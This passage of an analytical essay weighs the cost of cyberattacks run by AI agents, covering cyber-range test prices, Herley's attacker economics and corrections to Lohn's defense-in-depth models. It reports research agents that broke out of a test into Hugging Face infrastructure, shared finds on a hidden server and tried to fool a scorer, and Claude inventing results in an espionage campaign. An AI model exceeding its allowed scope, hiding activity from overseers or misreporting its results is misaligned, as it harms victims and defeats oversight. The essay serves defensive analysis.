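This part of the story supports MalwareTech's view that newly discovered flaws matter less than the network behind them. The agents would have gained far less from the stolen credential if the account had held only the rights it needed. Giving the account too many rights also illustrates the main weakness in Lohn's case for layered defenses, because a single credential opened several clusters at once.

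The error had apparently existed for years. Large organizations have many such errors, and most do no harm because few intruders ever get near them. A large group of agents is more likely to find them because it can search places where a person wouldn't bother to look. noze quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Given the tempo of the attack, persistent parallel searching is probably a bigger reason for this than speed.

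OpenAI recommends much the same hardening as others do, and adds that controls should be independent of each other. It also recommends that companies keep testing their defenses with their own agents, because a few unrelated changes can make a safe configuration unsafe.

### Campaigns that people directed

The best-known case linked to a government is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group got into a handful of its roughly 30 targets. In its November report, Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

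If a campaign here means the work against one target, 30 targets would have required between 120 and 180 human decisions, which a small team could make without much trouble. This is decent evidence for the claim by Mittelsteadt and colleagues that agents relax the limit human attention sets on how many intrusions a group can run. The percentage is less informative, because the remaining 10 to 20% of the work included choosing the targets and approving the riskiest steps, without which the campaign would have failed.

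Many accounts of GTG-1002 still repeat Anthropic's initial claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is roughly a thousand times lower and much less remarkable for a group running several agents at once. It also can't be compared with the 2.7 actions a minute at Hugging Face, because an agent may make several model requests for each command it runs.

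Claude also sometimes invented results during the campaign. For example, it reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its findings, and Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Adding agents doesn't fix the problem, because if every agent's findings need human checking, the checking grows with the number of agents and the attackers soon run short of attention again.

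The Hugging Face intrusion suggests a way around this. A second agent reproduced the crucial discovery before hundreds of others acted on it, and no person was involved. Reproduction works well for claims that are easy to test, such as "this credential opens that account". It would presumably help less with judging which stolen documents matter.

*Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, a wiki entry, reports that a single operator used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. That is an average of less than a week per target, for work that had previously taken a team. Gambit Security disclosed the campaign in late February 2026, after it recovered some of the attacker's materials.

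This operator, like the amateur who broke into at least fourteen companies, shows how far AI can extend one person's reach. Neither case provides much evidence about large numbers of agents. An attacker who uses a capable assistant to handle targets one after another strains defenders differently from one who attacks all nine on the same afternoon.

### How common such attacks are

The campaigns described here are consistent with MalwareTech's claim that attacks run entirely by AI are extremely rare. People directed GTG-1002 and the Mexican campaign, and the Hugging Face intrusion was an accident. Schneier compares that intrusion with the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped.

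The accident also happened under unusual conditions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber filters that customers encounter. In a follow-up test, OpenAI found that using the standard instructions and software from its products could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

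That result is preliminary, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in it. It is also more reassuring about accidents than about crime, because the product instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds, while a criminal would tell it to attack. Filters that block dangerous requests are a more relevant obstacle to criminals, but they don't protect anyone from an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

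The largest known case shows what hundreds of capable agents can do with few restrictions, rather than what criminals can do today. In some ways it may understate the danger, because the agents were not pursuing money or sabotage, spent much of their effort trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist in the form they imagined, and lost their coordinators halfway through. OpenAI expects attackers to build such groups deliberately and calls this a credible near-term threat. The company also sells AI for defense, but the incident makes its forecast hard to dismiss.

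The number of known cases is also a poor guide to the real number. In all three campaigns, investigators had evidence from the attacker's side. Anthropic ran the model GTG-1002 used, Gambit Security recovered the Mexican operator's materials, and Hugging Face retrieved logs from the agents' outside base. A victim with only its own records may not be able to tell agents from people. Known cases therefore come disproportionately from attackers who used a commercial model or left records where investigators could get them.

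Identifying the attacker was difficult even with good records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. But the company didn't know which model the system used, and suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on July 20. On June 27, an alert had led its staff to earlier agents that were misusing the software server, but they had decided the test didn't need to be stopped. Since a company can miss what its own agents are doing, other organizations have probably missed some agent activity too.

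Publicity also exaggerates the role of AI in attacks. AI companies and security vendors both have reasons to publish dramatic cases, and a campaign that only used a chatbot to write a script can easily be described as an AI attack. The forum evidence from Hughes and colleagues also suggests that ordinary criminals made limited use of AI, at least until early 2026.

MalwareTech is therefore probably still right about what most organizations face. But he attributes this to criminals having cheaper and easier options, and that could change quickly. Before July 2026, one could also argue that agents were rare because they weren't good enough to break into a serious company. That argument no longer works, so the remaining question is whether the results are worth the price.

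## What an attempt costs and which targets become worthwhile

A criminal who pays for attacks needs to earn more from them, on average, than they cost. Many attempts fail, so each success also has to cover the cost of the failures. The expected cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. If an attempt costs $100 and works 2% of the time, an attacker can expect to spend $5,000 for each break-in.

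### When an attack pays

If one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, then *N* attempts cost *Nc* and produce *Np* successes on average, or *c*/*p* per success. This estimate holds for an attacker who sends one agent against each of a thousand companies, even if the agents all share the same blind spots, as long as *p* is the average over all those companies. It can be badly wrong for an attacker who keeps retrying one company, because the agent may be unable to breach that network no matter how many times it tries.

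The attacker also risks being caught, which could mean losing accounts, servers or tools, or going to prison. If each attempt carries a probability *q* of a loss *L*, and a successful attack is worth *V*, the average profit per attempt is *pV* − *c* − *qL*. The attack pays when

*V* > *c*/*p* + *qL*/*p*

Failed attempts raise both terms on the right. Suppose each attempt costs $200, works half the time, and carries a 1% chance of a loss that the attacker puts at $50,000. Each success then costs an average of $400 in attempts and $1,000 in expected losses. Making attempts free would reduce that total by less than a third.

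As attempts get cheaper, the risk of getting caught becomes a larger part of what deters attackers, and there is some evidence that agents are not reducing that risk as quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by a security testing company, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. This is only one comparison of two models, but it suggests that agents can get a good deal better at breaking in without getting much better at staying hidden.

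### Why most people used to be spared

*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft, argues that most people can't be facing the attacker security engineers have traditionally planned for, who tries every available method until one works. About two billion people used the internet at the time. Even if there had been two million attackers, a third as many as the world's software developers, users would have outnumbered them a thousand to one. Most users also ignored most security advice and came to little harm.

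Herley explained this by cost, dividing attacks into two kinds according to how their cost grows with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, it grows much more slowly than that number. Phishing emails and worms are scalable because doubling the number of targets costs the attacker almost nothing. Most types of attack are non-scalable, which means their cost is proportional to the number of targets, because each one takes some work. Examples include researching someone before writing them an email and guessing a password from the name of somebody's dog.

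Scalable attacks reach everyone, but they are easy to notice and attract defenders and rival criminals. Non-scalable attacks may work much better on any one person, but they take too many resources to try on everybody, so the attacker has to guess in advance who is worth attacking.

That guess is hard to make. In Herley's example, an attack is profitable against one person in 10,000, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. He therefore has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, by the figures Herley cites, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to be positive for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it. Doctors also had decades of cases to learn from, whereas the attacker has to find profitable victims before he can learn what distinguishes them.

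Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) argues that an attacker who spends effort on each target needs value to be easy to see and concentrated in a few victims. Everyone else mostly escapes, Herley later wrote, "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted".

### How agents change the calculation

Agents can do much of the research and improvisation that made non-scalable attacks expensive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect them to tailor attacks to thousands of targets at once, limited mainly by processing power. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, who runs Britain's NCSC, thinks the danger comes more from old weaknesses that organizations have tolerated for too long, and that attackers can now find at scale, than from new kinds of attack.

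Agents can lower the price of attacking each target, but they don't make these attacks scalable in Herley's sense. Each target still needs its own computing, so attacking a thousand companies costs roughly a thousand times as much as attacking one.

In Herley's example, the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, given the cost of an attempt and the gain from a success. If the cost falls a hundredfold, one success in 2,000 is enough, and the telltale trait has to be only five times as common among profitable victims as among other people. A trait as crude as the victim's industry might be enough. If the cost falls 500-fold, the attacker can pick victims at random and still break even.

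Agents also undermine Herley's argument that users far outnumber attackers. If each of his two million attackers ran a thousand agents, there would be one agent for each of the two billion users. Cost would still protect most people, because hardly anyone's email account is worth the roughly $168 that a break-in cost in a December 2026 test. At that price, attacking every user would cost $336 billion.

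The biggest change is probably for targets of middling value, such as small companies, schools and clinics. Suppose a break-in at a small accounting firm would earn a criminal $3,000. If a successful break-in costs $8,000, the firm is safe because attacking it would lose money. If an attempt costs $168 and works one time in five, a success costs $840 on average. The attack is then worthwhile, even if the firm's defenses haven't changed, unless the risk of getting caught and the work of collecting the money outweigh the remaining $2,160.

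### What the published tests cost

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for measuring attack skills. In April, Claude Mythos Preview took over a range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The range has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, with a budget of 100 million tokens each time.

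MalwareTech priced that budget at $2,500 to $12,500. The low end corresponds to $25 per million tokens if the model only read text, and the high end to $125 if it only wrote text. At the 30% success rate, that is about $8,000 to $42,000 per success. He remarked that a criminal could easily hire several human operators for the money.

MalwareTech's estimate is probably too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic charged about five times as much per token for Mythos Preview, which would bring the cost of a similar run to around $425 and the cost per success to around $1,400. MalwareTech's estimate is probably higher because it seems to assume full price for every token. An agent rereads its own history at every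 step, and AI companies give a large discount on text the model has recently processed.

The success rate is also uncertain, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the same cyber range in six of ten attempts. If the cost of an attempt stayed the same, the higher success rate halved the cost per success.

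GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on a harder range, Zero Energy, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours, according to Constantin. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours, and succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. If every attempt succeeds, the cost per success equals the cost per attempt. Twelve successful runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but they make a success rate below about 75% unlikely, so its cost per success is probably no more than about $225 unless a few unusually expensive runs pushed the average well above the median.

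| Model and range | Full takeovers | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, at MalwareTech's prices | 3 of 10 | $2,500 to $12,500 | $8,000 to $42,000 |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, scaled from AISI's figure for Opus | 3 of 10 | about $425 | about $1,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | $429 (median) | about $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | $168 (median) | about $168 |

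### Why the two tests are hard to compare

The drop from $8,000 to $168 in eight months, a factor of about 50, understates how much cheaper hacking became, because the later models were tested on a harder network. The earlier network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route into it. Zero Energy had no planted route and, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had stronger security controls.

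The setup error in the December test favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they had no login credentials but started in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. This matters less for the comparison than it might seem, because The Last Ones also began after the attacker had gained access to the network. It matters more for estimating the price of a complete attack from the outside, which neither test measured.

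Nobody was defending either network, although Zero Energy had automated controls, and in April the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Both tests therefore measure *c*/*p* under conditions that favor the attacker, and they leave out the consequences of being caught. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

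The cleanest evidence comes from the models that AISI tested on the same network. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. On that one network, GPT-6 Astra cost $429 per success, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, cost $168.

GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper than GPT-6 Astra mostly because it finished in just over a third of the time. Their hourly costs were similar, at about $11 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6 Astra (median cost divided by median time). Few people who can break into a hardened network work for $11 an hour, so MalwareTech's comparison with hired operators no longer holds for an attacker who can use a model like this without restrictions.

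But twelve successes on one network don't show how many other networks the model could break into. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, though the same model took over AISI's hardened network every time. The two organizations may mean different things by "hardened", and the extra starting access probably helped the model in AISI's test. An attacker working through a list of real companies needs to know the average success rate across the list, which neither AISI nor Irregular has measured.

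### When a bigger budget is worth it

Attackers partly choose what an attempt costs, because an agent can stop early or keep going. In the April test, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. Later work summarized on AISI's blog found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A model that fails within a fixed budget may succeed for an attacker who pays more.

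Doubling an attack's budget lowers the expected cost per success only if it more than doubles the success rate. Suppose an agent succeeds 5% of the time on a $100 budget, 30% on $200 and 45% on $400. The expected cost per success is then $2,000, about $667 and about $889, respectively. The $200 budget is the best value, so an attacker with many possible victims would do better to spend $200 on each of two companies than $400 on one.

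Attackers who target a whole network probably benefit at first from letting an agent keep working, because one that stops at step 16 of 32 has usually gained little. This is one reason to be careful with low success rates from short tests. Eventually, though, an agent that is stuck only adds to the cost. A spy agency that wants one particular ministry's files may keep paying well past that point because it has no substitute target.

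### Cheaper models a few months behind

Criminals can run open-weight models without AI companies seeing what they do, and the best of these models are only months behind the best closed ones. In AISI's July comparison, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The size of the gap depended on the test. On short tasks that each measure one skill, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan.

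The open models were much cheaper. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been among the best models for hacking. A low price per attempt helps an attacker only if some attempts succeed, and AISI reported no full takeover by either open model.

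Price matters more on tasks that the cheaper model can reliably do. On short tasks that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved every time, the average cost was $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek. So cheap open models may first affect easy targets, because an attacker can afford to try thousands of simple break-ins and ignore the networks where they fail.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models should have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and should match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns against such projections because its measurements don't show whether open models can repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models have made since April. A joint test with its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, also trailed the leading US closed models. The forecast is only a rough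 guide to how long defenders might have, and it could easily be off by several months.

### What else the attacker has to pay for

At $168 an attempt, attacking a thousand companies once each would cost $168,000 in computing and keep a thousand agents busy for about 15 hours. If ten of the companies paid, the attacker would need $16,800 from each to cover the computing. An established ransomware crew could probably afford to risk that much money, but a teenager with a stolen credit card couldn't.

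Access to the best models is a bigger obstacle. The $168 figure applies only to someone who can use the model without its safeguards, as AISI could. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also watches accounts it considers risky and, according to Thesis9, offers a less restricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra only to approved security users. These measures raise the attacker's real cost by an amount that nobody outside the companies can easily estimate. They don't affect open-weight models, whose safeguards AISI found to be little hindrance.

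Attackers also have to turn a break-in into money, a step Herley thought security research had neglected. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen banking password needs a money mule, a person who receives the money and sends it on in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers, so the trade was limited by recruiting mules rather than by stealing passwords. Herley also cites an estimate that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

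Those examples are old and mostly concern consumers. Ransomware has made it easier to profit from companies because the victim sends the money. MalwareTech notes that criminals can demand more when they hold more of the network hostage. Somebody still has to negotiate and launder the payment, and AISI's prices exclude that work because its tests end once the model controls the network. Spies may need only access to the network, and Herley limited his argument to attackers who want money.

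The last limit is competition from existing criminal services. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand infected machines in developed countries, or less than 20 cents each. No frontier model can match that price, but the buyer gets access only to a random computer. Criminals also sell access to company networks, and MalwareTech treats such services as a reason not to bother with AI.

Purchased footholds could just as well make agents more useful. The models in AISI's December test started with roughly the access that such a foothold provides, and ransomware crews still mostly carry out the steps that follow by hand. An attacker could buy the foothold cheaply and have an agent do the more expensive work that comes after it.

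Some attackers seem to have started to find the price acceptable. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not yet risen in step with the record number of software fixes. By late November, NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Organizations in several sectors reported incidents involving ready-made agent software originally written for testing defenses. NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to this software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

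NCSC published no count of these attacks, and "AI-assisted" covers much more than agents working alone. But NCSC's description of the attacks fits Herley's economics well. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the software gave them no tools that a typical attacker lacked. The software searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale, so it could find things like a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

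## When many attempts meet many layers

At $168 an attempt, an attacker can afford thousands of attempts. How much they achieve depends on how many defenses each attempt has to get past, a relationship Lohn models with a few equations. He built two of his three models in 2019 and added the third in an April 2025 paper. The paper's May 2026 revision keeps the same equations and examples. Lohn's main claim is that a few more defenses, or slightly better ones, can offset enormous growth in the number of attacks. That claim holds up fairly well, but some of his numbers don't.

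### Blocking every attempt

In the simplest model, an attacker has to get past every layer in a single attempt. It uses four quantities:

- *n* is the number of layers.
- *p* is the probability that one layer fails to stop an attempt, because the attempt either defeats the layer or avoids it. (In earlier formulas, *p* described a whole attempt.)
- *N* is the number of attempts.
- *L* is the probability that at least one attempt gets past all the layers.

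If the layers fail independently, an attempt passes all of them with probability *p*^*n*. If the attempts are independent too, the formula for repeated attempts becomes

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

When *L* is small, it is close to *N* times *p*^*n*, so a network can withstand about *L*/*p*^*n* attempts before the risk of a breach reaches *L*.

In Lohn's example, each layer fails 43% of the time and the defender accepts a 0.1% risk of a breach. At that risk, ten layers can withstand only about 5 attempts, twenty about 21,000, and thirty about 100 million, because each extra layer multiplies the number of attempts they can withstand by 2.3. Cutting the failure rate of the ten layers from 43% to 18% does as much good as adding ten more.

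If each of the roughly 6,280 clusters of actions at Hugging Face had been an independent attempt, the chance of at least one success would have been 74% against ten of these weak layers and 0.03% against twenty.

Lohn gives every layer the same failure rate, which is a cautious choice. Two layers that each fail half the time let through 25% of attempts. If one layer fails 10% of the time and the other 90%, the average failure rate is the same, but only 9% of attempts get through.

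### Buying time

In Lohn's delay model, attackers can break any layer eventually, but each layer takes time, during which the defender may notice them and throw them out. The attacker's chance of success depends on how long a layer takes to break compared with how long the defender takes to notice. If the two times are equal on average, an attacker gets past one layer unnoticed 37% of the time, and past ten layers about once in 22,000 attacks.

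If both sides become twice as fast, this ratio stays the same, and so does the chance that any one attack succeeds. But attackers can fit twice as many attacks into a month, so the monthly risk goes up. A few extra layers make up for this. When the two sides are equally fast, 21 layers keep the breach risk below 0.1% across a million attacks, and 35 layers do so across a trillion.

The defender does much worse if only the attackers speed up. If they alone become twice as fast, those 21 layers let through about 27 of a million attacks, and the defender needs 42 layers to get back to the original risk.

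Few organizations have even 21 layers of defense, let alone 42. Lohn's examples for a company network are passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, anomaly detection, intrusion detection and restricted permissions. A company would need several of each to reach 21, and two antivirus products are unlikely to fail independently.

### Attackers that learn

So far, every attempt starts from scratch. In Lohn's third model, a layer that an attacker has broken stays broken for that attacker. On average, an attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times before breaking a layer, so a campaign against *n* layers involves about

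*m* = *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*

failed attempts. With 15 layers that each fail 5% of the time, *m* is 15 × 19, or 285. An attacker who had to pass all 15 in one attempt would practically never succeed, but 285 failures are nothing to an agent.

The defender therefore has to catch the attacker along the way. Let *d* be the chance of detecting each failed attempt, and *A* the number of attackers. One attacker gets through a whole campaign undetected with probability (1 − *d*)^*m*, and the chance that at least one of them does is

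*L* = 1 − (1 − (1 − *d*)^*m*)^*A*

Lohn's main example has 15 layers, a 5% failure rate, a 5% detection rate and 100,000 attackers. Each attacker has about a one in 2.2 million chance of getting through every layer, and the risk that at least one succeeds is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers cuts this risk to about 2 in 100 million, while doubling only the number of attackers raises it to about 9%.

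Lohn also derives a rule of thumb that *nd*/*p* should exceed the natural logarithm of the number of attackers by clearly more than one. *nd*/*p* is roughly how many times the defender would detect an average campaign if it continued after being detected. In his example, *nd*/*p* is 15 and the logarithm of 100,000 attackers is about 11.5. Ten times as many attackers would add only 2.3 to the logarithm, which two or three more layers would offset.

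The example is much more sensitive to its other assumptions. The figures below are new calculations with Lohn's formula, not results from his paper. If the defender detects only 1% of failed attempts, a single attacker has a 6% chance of getting in, and about 5,700 of the 100,000 succeed. It would take 76 layers to bring the risk of any breach back below 5%. If instead the 15 layers share a weakness and act as only 5, about 765 attackers succeed. In both cases, at least one breach is almost certain.

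A breach also becomes almost certain if agents get better at breaking layers but no better at hiding. Suppose each attempt to break a layer succeeds 10% of the time instead of 5%. A campaign then takes 135 failed attempts instead of 285, which gives the defender fewer chances to notice, and about 100 attackers get through. GPT-6 Astra improved in roughly this way, since Irregular found it much better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly better at evasion.

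### Attackers that get lucky

A more basic problem with Lohn's figure of just under 5% is that his formula assumes every attacker needs the average number of failures. Among 100,000 attackers, some will be lucky and break several layers within a few tries, and they are the most likely to get in.

At each layer, an attacker keeps trying until it breaks through or is noticed. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and about a 4.75% chance of failing and being noticed. The attacker therefore breaks through about 51% of the time, whereas Lohn's formula implies 38%. The chance of getting past all 15 layers is about one in 22,000. Out of 100,000 attackers, four or five should succeed, and the chance that at least one does is about 99%.

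The table compares the two methods. All the figures in the right-hand column are new calculations, as are those in the left-hand column for more attackers, weaker detection and a shared weakness.

| Case | Breach risk, Lohn's formula | Breach risk, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 5% detection, 100,000 attackers | 4.4% | 99% |
| The same with 200,000 attackers | 8.6% | over 99.9% |
| The same with 10% detection | about 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
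| The same with 30 layers | about 2 in 100 million | 0.02% |
| The same with 1% detection | almost certain | almost certain |
| 15 layers that act as 5 | almost certain | almost certain |

Lohn's general claim holds after this correction. Each extra layer still roughly halves an attacker's chance, so one more layer offsets a doubling of attackers, and 22 layers bring the risk back below 5%. But a security team that took the paper's example as a target would be badly exposed. The correction also changes the advice a little. Doubling the layers and doubling the detection rate help about equally in Lohn's formula, but doubling the layers helps far more once luck is included.

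### Layers that fail together

All of this assumes that getting past one layer doesn't make the next one easier. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), which introduced the blocking and delay models, relaxed that assumption with a factor *f*. Once one layer has failed, each further layer fails with probability *fp* instead of *p*, so an attempt passes all *n* layers with probability *f*^(*n* − 1) × *p*^*n*. The newer paper leaves this factor out.

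If *f* were 1.5, each later layer would fail about 65% of the time instead of 43%, and the twenty layers that withstood 21,000 attempts would withstand about ten. The defender would need 38 layers to get back to 21,000.

The best measurements of how security products fail together are more than a decade old. *Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) used data from the testing company NSS Labs, which ran known exploits against 37 security products. On average, a single endpoint product, which runs on the protected computer, missed 45.4% of exploits, and both products in a pair missed 26.0%. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed about 21%. For firewalls and intrusion prevention systems, one device missed 5.8% on average and two missed 0.8%, compared with about 0.3% if their failures had been independent. These results correspond to an *f* of roughly 1.3 for endpoint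 products and 2.4 for network devices.

The gap widens as the number of devices grows. In one test of nine firewalls, a model that assumed the firewalls failed independently predicted that no exploit would get past more than three, but 8 of the 1,711 exploits got past all nine. Nobody would install nine firewalls in a row, but the result shows how many attempts can help an attacker find an exploit that passes every layer. If the firewalls had failed independently, an exploit would have had about one chance in four trillion of passing all nine. Instead, an attacker picking exploits at random would have needed about 200 tries. Frei attributes the overlap to vendors drawing on the same threat intelligence and vulnerability research, and so having the same gaps.

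Boggs, Du and Stolfo report a more encouraging result in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*. They collected malicious spam for five and a half weeks, sorted the attacks into 36 groups, and tested them against more than 40 products, most of them antivirus engines. On average, the products overlapped only slightly more than independent ones would. The best antivirus product missed 7 groups, and the best service for rating web domains missed 14. Both missed the same three groups, almost exactly the number expected if their misses were independent, and a spam filter caught all three.

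Even a slight overlap can matter, though. Boggs and colleagues give the example of two products that detect 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2 between their results. They expect the pair to detect slightly less than the 98% that independent products would. The standard formula gives 95.6%, so the share of attacks that get past both more than doubles, from 2% to 4.4%.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Boggs and colleagues mostly describe the average pair of products, while Frei's most striking result concerns the few exploits that get past everything. An attacker with a handful of attempts mainly faces the average case, but thousands of attempts make it possible to search for those few exploits.

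Using different software for each layer helps, but the layers may still share flaws. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) points out that programmers who work separately tend to make the same mistakes, and finds that assuming independent flaws overestimates the effort an attacker needs.

### Attempts that fail together

Attempts can also be alike, which helps the defender. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) imagines an attacking agent that knows a thousand techniques and a better defending agent that has guarded against a million. If chance partly determines what each agent knows, the attacker needs only one technique the defender missed. If the defending agent knows everything the attacking agent does, all thousand attempts fail.

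Copies of one model are probably closer to the second case. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on estimating quantities. The errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, versus about 0.6 for two different models. Almost all of the similarity between runs came from the model's average error on each question. Once the researchers accounted for that average, the runs varied independently. By analogy, an attacker's retries against one company may well be independent, but their shared success rate against that company might be close to zero.

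Small models guessing quantities are very different from agents breaking into networks, but the same pattern appears in other research. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that treating every task as having average difficulty overstates what repeated security assessments will find, even if the attempts at each task are independent. Four tries on CWE-bench fell short of the simple prediction for this reason. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that when enough tasks have success rates near zero, extra attempts improve results as a power law, much more slowly than the exponential improvement the simple formula predicts.

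*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for how slowly the share of unsolved tasks falls as attempts increase. If the share is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −*α*, halving it takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many attempts. With *α* at 0.5, each halving takes four times as many, so ten halvings take about a million times as many. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 30% of the time, about 20 would reduce the share by the same factor.

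The CWE-bench results suggest that an attacker can get more variety by mixing models, but this may work less well in future. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. The effect of sharing a developer is less certain, because the 2026 study of small models found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs.

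Similarity between attempts helps the defender, but only a little relative to how much it reduces the number of useful attempts. If 21,000 attempts are equivalent to only 100 independent ones, and each layer fails 43% of the time, the defender needs 14 layers instead of 20. By contrast, a modest dependence between layers nearly doubled the number needed. A defender should therefore worry more about whether the layers are independent than about whether the attempts are.

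Lohn reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, finding that similarity among attackers mattered more than similarity among defenses. But he modeled attacker similarity by multiplying the probability that every attacker fails by a factor *g* for each additional attacker, which can produce impossible probabilities when there are many attackers. With ten of the weak layers, 1,000 attackers and a *g* of only 1.001, the formula puts the probability that all the attackers fail above 200%.

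### Shared discoveries and shared repairs

In the learning model, attackers don't tell each other which layers they have broken, and repairing a layer after catching one attacker doesn't stop the others. Including the first kind of sharing would help the attackers, while including the second would help the defender.

In a 2025 paper on the offense-defense balance, Lohn notes that hackers who trade tools on forums risk defenders reading the forums too. Lohn makes an exception for hardware flaws, which are hard to patch even once defenders know about them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not risk exposing their finds this way, because they shared them on a server the company couldn't see.

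If 700 agents pool everything they learn about Lohn's 15 layers, they will fail about 285 times in total before getting through, which is less than once each. If each failure has a 5% chance of being detected, the defender catches about 14 agents. If catching an agent only removes that agent, the rest get in. If the defender repairs every layer whenever it catches an agent, the group loses its progress after about 20 failures, roughly the number it takes to break one layer. Sharing then gives the agents very little advantage over a single attacker who makes the same number of attempts.

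The model is too pessimistic about the defender's chances because it leaves out repairs that block many attackers at once. Changing a password, for example, locks out everyone who had found the old one. If 700 agents each made one attempt against these layers, the defender would detect about 33 of them, and any one of those detections could lead to a repair that set back all the other agents. Using many agents would then hurt the attackers, because it would give the defender more chances to detect an attempt and make such a repair.

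Which omission matters more depends on whether discoveries spread faster than repairs. At Hugging Face, discoveries spread about two days ahead of repairs. In the closest model in Lohn's 2019 paper, several attackers break a shared set of defenses while the defender finds and fixes the broken ones. The number of layers must exceed the number of attackers multiplied by the time to fix a layer and divided by the time to break one. If fixing takes ten times as long as breaking, the defender needs more than 10 layers against one attacker and more than 1,000 against a hundred. Lohn compares this to whack-a-mole and considers it untenable against many attackers.

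The number of layers needed now grows in proportion to the number of attackers instead of its logarithm. The newer paper's reassuring result therefore depends on each attacker having to break the layers alone, which parallel agents under one operator don't have to do.

### Models that favor the attacker

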